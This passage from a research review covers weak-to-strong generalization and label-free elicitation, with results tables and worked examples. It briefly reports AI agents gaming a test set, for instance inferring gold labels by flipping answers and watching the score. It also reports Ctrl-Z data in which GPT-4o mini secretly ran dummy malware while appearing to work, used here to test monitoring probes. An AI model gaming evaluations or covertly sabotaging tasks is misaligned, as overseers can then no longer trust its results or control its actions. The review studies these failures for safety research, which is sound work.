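A more selective approach uses weak labels only where the student needs them. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained Qwen-14B in this way:

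1. Train a classifier to predict whether the strong model will answer a question correctly, using gold labels from ARC, the set of school science questions.
2. Where the classifier is at least 80% sure that the model is right, keep the model's own answer as the label.
3. Elsewhere, use the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on the combined labels.

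The table shows PGR in percent with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. BoolQ and CosmosQA are reading comprehension datasets. In the last row, the student had the same extra training on ARC but used weak labels for every question.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Weak labels with confidence loss | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Selective labels | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |
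| Weak labels with extra training on ARC | 64.4 | 33.1 | 29.7 |

Selective training did best on all three datasets, but some of its gain over plain weak labels comes from extra training on gold labels for another task, not from better use of the weak ones. The last row shows that this extra training accounts for about three quarters of the gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA.

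The classifier also has to work on the new task. It was good at identifying the questions that Qwen-14B could answer on SciQ, which resembles ARC, but it was no better than guessing on GSM8K's math problems. Without gold labels from a similar task, it is hard to know when to trust the model over its supervisor. *Trust Functions* (2026) approaches the same problem by trying to identify which of the supervisor's weak labels are correct.

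### Many weak labels or a few good ones

Anyone with a limited budget for labels has to choose between quantity and quality. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this trade-off with the same pair of models as EleutherAI. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a gold label and 10 cents for a weak one. They trained Llama 3 8B first on the weak labels and then on the gold ones. The table shows the best accuracy they found at each budget, averaged over three datasets.

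| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

$65 buys 650 weak labels or 65 gold ones. If errors are independent, ten weak labels can carry more information than one gold label as long as they are more than about 68% accurate, so it makes sense to spend a small budget entirely on weak labels. With a larger budget, the student eventually has enough weak labels to learn most of what it can from them, and gold labels become worth their higher price.

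Label quality mattered for fine-tuning but hardly at all in prompts. When Mallen and Belrose added a few labeled examples to each prompt during fine-tuning, accuracy rose by up to five points at the same budget, and by about as much with weak labels as with gold ones. This fits the experiments on random labels, where examples in a prompt mostly showed the model what the task was. Errors in the labels used for fine-tuning do more harm because those labels also influence which rule the student learns.

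Stronger models seem to need fewer gold labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, 1,024 gold labels didn't reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama 3 8B, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge in Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten, although it had already been trained further after pretraining. If this trend continues, weak labels will less often be worth buying when gold labels are available. They would still be useful for tasks where nobody can provide gold labels.

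### Methods found by AI agents

The largest recent gains came from the AI agents in Wen and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026. On chat preferences, they reached a PGR of 0.97 with Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 0.23 for the best of the four methods that researchers had tuned. This took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test data came from these and from two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

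Wen and colleagues describe several of the agents' methods, but not the one that scored 0.97. Four of the methods they describe combine the strong model with weak labels in different ways.

| Method | Use of the strong model | Use of the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with weak labels | Finds a consistent direction in its activations | Set the sign, weight the examples and serve as targets | 0.93 |
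| Posterior labels | Gives zero-shot answers | Correct those answers where the supervisor seems reliable | 0.78 |
| Filtering by similarity | Shows which examples have similar activations | Serve as targets where they match those of similar examples | 0.75 |
| Confident examples first | None before training | Serve as targets, in order of the supervisor's confidence | 0.68 |

The first method applies CCS to pairs of inputs that contain the same two replies in opposite orders. It works as follows:

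1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the strong model and keep the one with the lowest loss.
2. Choose the probe's sign so that it agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. Give an example a high weight if the probe and the weak label agree and at least one of them is confident. Give it a very low weight if they disagree.
4. Fine-tune the strong model for one pass on examples sampled by weight, with the weak labels as targets.
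5. Make small random changes to the model's trainable parameters, and move toward those that make its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies.
6. Repeat all this 16 times and combine the predictions.

The second step uses weak labels to set the sign of CCS, where earlier work used gold labels, and a few hundred weak labels would normally be enough for this. But the weak labels also determine the weights and the training targets, so they contribute more than the choice of sign. The fifth step uses no labels, and many wrong rules would satisfy it equally well, so it can only sharpen the rule that the earlier steps selected. Wen and colleagues don't report results with each step removed, so how much the weak labels contribute at each step is unknown.

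The second method states the roles of the model and the labels explicitly. For each example, it calculates

P(answer | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | answer) × P(answer)

The second-to-last factor models the supervisor's errors, which can depend on how confident the supervisor is and how stable the strong model's answers are. The last factor is the strong model's prior for the example, based on its zero-shot answers to several prompts with the replies in both orders. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. The method then re-estimates the supervisor's errors from the student's predictions and repeats the process once more.

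Suppose the strong model gives reply A a probability of 80%, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right 75% of the time, A's weight is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and B's is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, so the new label is 0.20 / 0.35, or 57%, for A. If the supervisor were right 60% of the time, the label would be 73% for A, and if the supervisor guessed at random, the label would stay at 80%. When the strong model has no preference, the label gives the supervisor's choice a probability equal to the supervisor's accuracy.

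The method estimates the supervisor's errors without gold labels, using how the weak labels relate to the strong model's own answers. But if the two models make the same mistake, the data contain no evidence of it, and the method assigns more confidence to the wrong answer.

### How far the agents' results can be trusted

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Suppose 100 runs are all about 75% accurate, and their scores on 1,000 test questions vary independently by chance. The best run will score about 3.4 points above the average. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, that adds 0.17 to the best run's PGR.

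In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. Some agents also worked out individual gold labels by changing their answer to one question and checking whether the score went up.

The "confident examples first" method trains on the examples the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them. One of the four methods the researchers had tuned also trained on confident labels, but none of the four scored above 0.23. The order of training may explain part of the difference between 0.23 and 0.68, but the agents also made many more scored attempts, which may explain part of it too.

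Tests on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied two of the agents' methods to judging math solutions and code, changing only their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about double that of the human-tuned methods, so overfitting to the chat data can't fully explain the method's success.

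The other method reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. It failed on code because it relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker there than on math and too weak for the method to work.

The posterior method brought no clear gain over ordinary training on Claude Sonnet 4, again because the zero-shot answers were weak. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to bring out what the model knew, since they had only asked it to choose A or B without reasoning first.

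They recommend using entirely new datasets to test the methods that agents discover. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used this kind of check on a different problem, that of reducing faults such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods did carry over to held-out tests.

### Choosing among the model's rules

These experiments suggest that the pretrained model supplies a set of candidate rules, some much easier to learn than others, and that the weak labels help choose among them. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description, the labels are evidence for the supervisor's rule, but that evidence has to outweigh the student's prior preference for the correct rule.

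That preference lasts longer when the supervisor's rule is harder to learn. For example, the supervisor who reads every review literally mislabels the quarter that are sarcastic. Suppose the student initially considers the right rule a million times as plausible as the literal one, and expects 10% of labels to be wrong at random. Each mislabeled sarcastic review makes the literal rule nine times as plausible relative to the right one (0.9 / 0.1), so seven of them are enough to overcome the million-to-one odds. Seven will appear in about 28 labels. An ideal learner would therefore need only a few labels to see that the task is about whether reviews are favorable, and would start copying the supervisor after a few dozen.

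The student models in Burns et al. trained on far more labels than that and still beat their supervisors, so a small model's mistakes must be much harder for a large model to learn than a simple rule about sarcasm. That would explain why the students learned the mistakes only gradually, and why they lost their advantage when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer.

Human supervisors may be easier to imitate than small models, because pretraining already requires predicting many human misconceptions. A student trained on human labels may therefore go from learning the task to learning its supervisors' mistakes with much less training.

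## Where label-free methods fail

The simplest failure occurs when the task description leaves out what the person wants. Wen and colleagues deliberately created this case in the poem experiment, where the better poem was always the one containing the word "sun". The prompt didn't mention this preference, and ICM with Llama 3.1 70B did no better than guessing.

The model can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun". It only lacked information about which rule to apply, and a few hundred weak labels could have supplied that. Asking the model which poem mentions the sun would probably work too, but only for someone who can put the preference into words. A failure is more worrying when the prompt states the task and the method still performs a different one.

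### What salience means

Wen and colleagues explain the poem result by saying the preference wasn't "salient" to the model, meaning the model doesn't readily pick it out when nothing indicates which feature is wanted. Researchers have no agreed way to measure salience, and in 2023 Burns and colleagues listed finding a good definition as an open question. They used several indirect measures, including how well the model does the task when prompted and how well a linear probe can read the answer from its activations. They also suggested that bringing out a salient concept should require little change to the model.

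Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured something closer to the definition. They gave GPT-3 models labeled examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. For example, every favorable review in a prompt might also end with an exclamation point. They then checked which feature the models used. The models strongly preferred sentiment to shallow features like punctuation. Instructions and meaningful label words often shifted a preference, but were less effective against a strong one.

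The theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* suggests another measure, the number of bits needed to encode a rule's labels using the pretrained model's predictions. Suppose a model gives each label an average probability of 0.9 under one rule and 0.8 under another. For 100 examples, the first set of labels takes about 15 bits and the second about 32, which makes the first set about 130,000 times as probable. Small preferences on each example can add up to a large one across a dataset. But we can use this measure to compare two rules only after labeling the examples by both.

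Salience also depends on the prompt, so a single number for each model and feature can't capture it. When Farquhar and colleagues applied PCA and k-means to Chinchilla-70B's activations on TruthfulQA, accuracy improved after they added an instruction to interpret each question literally. The effect was less systematic with other models.

Without a measure of salience, researchers tend to call a feature salient because a method found it. This reasoning explains a failure afterwards but doesn't predict the next one.

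### Features that compete with the truth

Canavan and colleagues published the broadest test of these failures in early 2026. They tried three ways of prompting: zero-shot, with randomly labeled examples, and with labels from bootstrapping. They also tried untrained probes, CCS and PCA. They trained one further probe on correct labels for an easy task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger, but gave it no labels for the task being tested. For comparison, they ran prompts and probes with gold labels.

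The first experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, which had to answer without writing reasoning. Each prompt contained a GSM8K math problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model judged whether the first solution was more correct. The researchers then added an irrelevant feature to one randomly chosen solution.

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
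| A character's opinion | The prompt says that a professor gave this solution's answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient of the three. But a professor's answer is also evidence. A student unsure of the solution would be sensible to lean toward it, and a single prompt gives no sign that this professor's answers are random. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a small model reasonably deferring to the professor on problems it couldn't work through.

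That excuse doesn't apply to the next two datasets, where the competing features were already in the text. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels, as they should. Every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched the stance labels better when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

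This may be partly because the model doesn't know the relevant facts. Whether a political claim is true often depends on a particular budget figure or voting record that an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned, but the claim's political leaning shows in its wording. A method that can't separate the statements by truth may separate them by some other difference instead.

Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for the failures on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from a news site, because the prompt includes the whole comment. The model had to judge either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit, depending on the prompt. When the task was to judge sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. A different method succeeded on each dataset,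 so someone with a new task wouldn't know which to choose.

### Unbalanced training data

Most benchmarks have about as many true statements as false ones. A person looking for rare events, such as an AI system breaking a rule, will have mostly harmless examples and no labels to balance them with. This imbalance should be a problem for CCS and PCA probes, because it makes subtracting the average activations shrink the difference between true and false. If every solution in the training set is wrong, the subtraction should remove that difference entirely.

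Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse, as expected. With only incorrect ones, they did at least as well as with a balanced set. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible explanation is that incorrect solutions vary more than correct ones in how true they look to the model. A solution with one small slip may look nearly true and a nonsensical one plainly false, so some variation along the same direction would survive the subtraction.

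The results were worse on a more realistic task, detecting malicious sequences of ten computer commands. The data came from an earlier project, Ctrl-Z, in which GPT-4o mini either did an assigned job honestly or secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware while appearing to do the job. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the tests used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious sequence gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons got above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70B model, although its training data contained no computer commands. On the 8B model it reached only 0.67.

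Suppose a detector's scores for safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of safe sequences. A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 then catches about a quarter of the malicious sequences, and one with an AUROC of 0.87 catches just under half.

Imbalance isn't the only cause. Zero-shot prompting doesn't use the training set, yet it also scored no higher than 0.75. Performance was already low with balanced data, and *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so sorting by length wouldn't help tell them apart.

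A probe could also score well on this data without detecting any malice, by recognizing the style of Llama 3.1 8B. That model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

### Questions without a factual answer

Some questions have no factual answer, or none that the model could work out. A useful method would give answers to these questions middling scores, so that a person could see which answers to rely on. Canavan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B by mixing GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms.

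They compared how widely a method's scores varied on the two kinds of question:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here G is the set of scores on math solutions, P is the set of scores on political claims, and μ is the average of each. The result is 1 if all the political claims get the same score, in the middle of the math scores, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores are distributed identically. The last term lowers the result for a method that only separates math from politics.

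Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method without gold labels for the task had a relative confidence below 60%. When the political and math scores have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means that the political scores vary about 82% as widely as the math scores. The methods without gold labels were therefore nearly as confident about political opinions as about math.

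CCS and bootstrapping failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated math from politics. Bootstrapping ranked the math solutions well but ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. It can turn a slight bias into a consistent rule because each round's answers become the next round's examples. Labels that follow the rule "liberal answers are correct" are also easy to predict and don't contradict each other, so a coherence score like ICM's would not penalize them.

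Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would mix math and politics this way in practice, and that the sharp contrast between the two probably caused some of the failures. The bootstrapping result is harder to dismiss because bootstrapping treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions.

### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues also tested two ideas for making label-free methods more reliable. One, ensembling, combines many probes in the hope that the truth is among the features they pick up. The researchers added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading PCA directions. A probe's sign is arbitrary, so they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the running total on more than half of the examples. This keeps the probes from canceling one another out, but it also favors any feature that many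 of them share, which may be a salient feature other than the truth.

The other idea is to add correct labels for an easy task. One version trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on correct labels for the number comparisons. A direction that tracks political leaning should then do badly, because political leaning can't predict which number is larger. Another version ensembles probes and weights each by its performance on the easy task. With the researchers' settings, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance.

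Both ideas sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three problems. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political feature on LIAR but not the toxicity feature on Civil Comments. Cluster normalization, which had worked against random words in earlier experiments, made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the distraction was a professor's opinion.

### When most people are wrong

People can name and look for features such as political leaning and toxicity. An error that nearly everyone shares is harder to detect, and it is the most serious problem for supervising systems more capable than people. A model trained on human text learns to predict what people will write, so it probably represents what they believe, including where they are wrong.

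Suppose a future model can tell which of 1,000 medical claims are true, and doctors' consensus is right about 900 of them. "True" and "what doctors believe" are both coherent rules. Each gives opposite answers to a claim and its negation, and each fits a prompt that asks whether the claim is correct, since the people who wrote the training text mostly called a claim "correct" when they believed it. If a label-free method finds the second rule, it gets 900 claims right and misses the 100 where a more capable system would have been most useful.

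Labels on easy questions don't help here, because the consensus answers to those questions are also the true ones. Adding more consistency rules might not help either, since the consensus answers can satisfy those rules just as well as the true answers do.

ICM's 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, is limited evidence against this fear, because many writers have already corrected those misconceptions. A researcher replicating ICM commented on Wen and colleagues' forum post that the model, when asked to explain its labels, described one group as factually correct claims and the other as myths and misconceptions. A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it chose its labels, but this one is plausible. People write about well-known myths as a category, so that category can be salient in its own right, which isn't true of errors that nobody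 has noticed.

### Why the failure goes unnoticed

Someone who wanted to know accuracy in the medical example would have to measure it against doctors' labels. The consensus rule would score 100% and the true rule 90%, so the better method would look worse.

Other ways of detecting failure are also unreliable. The experiments with political opinions show that a method can assign labels with high confidence even when the questions have no correct answer. A coherent set of labels may follow the wrong rule, and two label-free methods may agree because both picked up the same salient feature. Questions with known answers can expose a method that follows political leaning, but not one that follows the consensus.

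On LIAR, an experimenter without gold labels could ask for political stance and factual correctness separately and compare the answers. If the two properties are unrelated and both are evenly split, the answers should agree about half the time. Agreement on 90% of statements, or on only 10%, would show that at least one prompt isn't eliciting the intended feature. But the experimenter has to think of the competing feature first, so this check can't find errors they don't suspect.

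Canavan and colleagues warn that this could matter most for the tasks people want to use label-free methods for, such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways humans wouldn't notice. The detector might seem to work until a serious failure shows that it doesn't. Good results on GSM8K or a standard set of chat preferences would be little reassurance.

### What the failures imply about the prior

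These results support the claim that the prior determines the answers label-free methods reach, both right and wrong. The methods found the wanted feature when it was also the one the model most readily picked out. Otherwise, most of them found something else, even if the prompt named the right feature.

The prior controls a label-free method's result almost by definition, since only the prior, the prompt and the unlabeled examples can influence it. The prior may not have the same control over a student trained on weak labels, because the labels also give the student information about the task.

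The same results weaken the claim that labels are redundant. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose simple procedures nearly matched gold labels on several datasets, describe their tests as idealized. The training sets were roughly balanced, every example had an objective answer, and no common feature was more salient than the right one. People choose benchmark tasks partly for their clear questions and uncontroversial answers, and a model is likely to find the intended rule unaided on such tasks. A match under those conditions does not show how often real tasks meet them.

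### Whether weak labels would repair them

Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training or any other fine-tuning. They note that weak-to-strong methods rely on confidence losses similar to those in the label-free techniques they studied, but only some weak-to-strong methods do, and those might fail in the same ways. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels has no confidence loss, and the labels themselves are evidence against a wrong feature.

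How much weak labels help depends on the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor labels the statements in LIAR for factual correctness with 75% accuracy, and the mistakes are unrelated to politics. The labels will match the right rule 75% of the time and the political rule 50% of the time. About 75 labels are enough to tell the two rules apart with 99% confidence.

Now suppose the labeler knows the facts about half of the statements and calls the other half true whenever they are left-wing. If truth and political stance are unrelated and evenly split, these labels are also 75% accurate, but they fit the political rule 75% of the time too. More labels won't favor either rule, so which one the student learns depends on its prior, and the label-free experiments suggest it would learn the political one. The doctors' labels in the medical example are even less useful because they fit the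 wrong rule perfectly. Training on them would push a student toward the consensus even if its prior favored the truth.

The closest experimental work is on images. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies tasks in which a misleading feature usually goes along with the right answer, such as telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. The weak supervisor learns from photographs with gold labels, then labels new photographs for the student. The share of photographs that break the pattern may differ between the two sets.

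In the mathematical model, the student always outperforms its supervisor if the two shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. Increasing the difference from 10 points to 40 makes that square 16 times as large. Experiments on several image benchmarks supported the theory.

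Liu and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't require knowing which photographs break the pattern. After the usual training, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that tolerates some wrong labels. This consistently improved results across ten pairs of models, but it might not help with the problems above, where label-free methods were confident about the wrong things.

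The theory also assumes that both models can represent the right rule and that the supervisor learned from correct labels, so it doesn't cover errors that everyone shares. It also compares the student with its supervisor, not with a label-free method. A direct test would train Llama 3.1 8B on weak labels for LIAR, once with mistakes unrelated to political stance and once with mistakes correlated with it, and compare both students with the label-free methods whose answers followed political stance.
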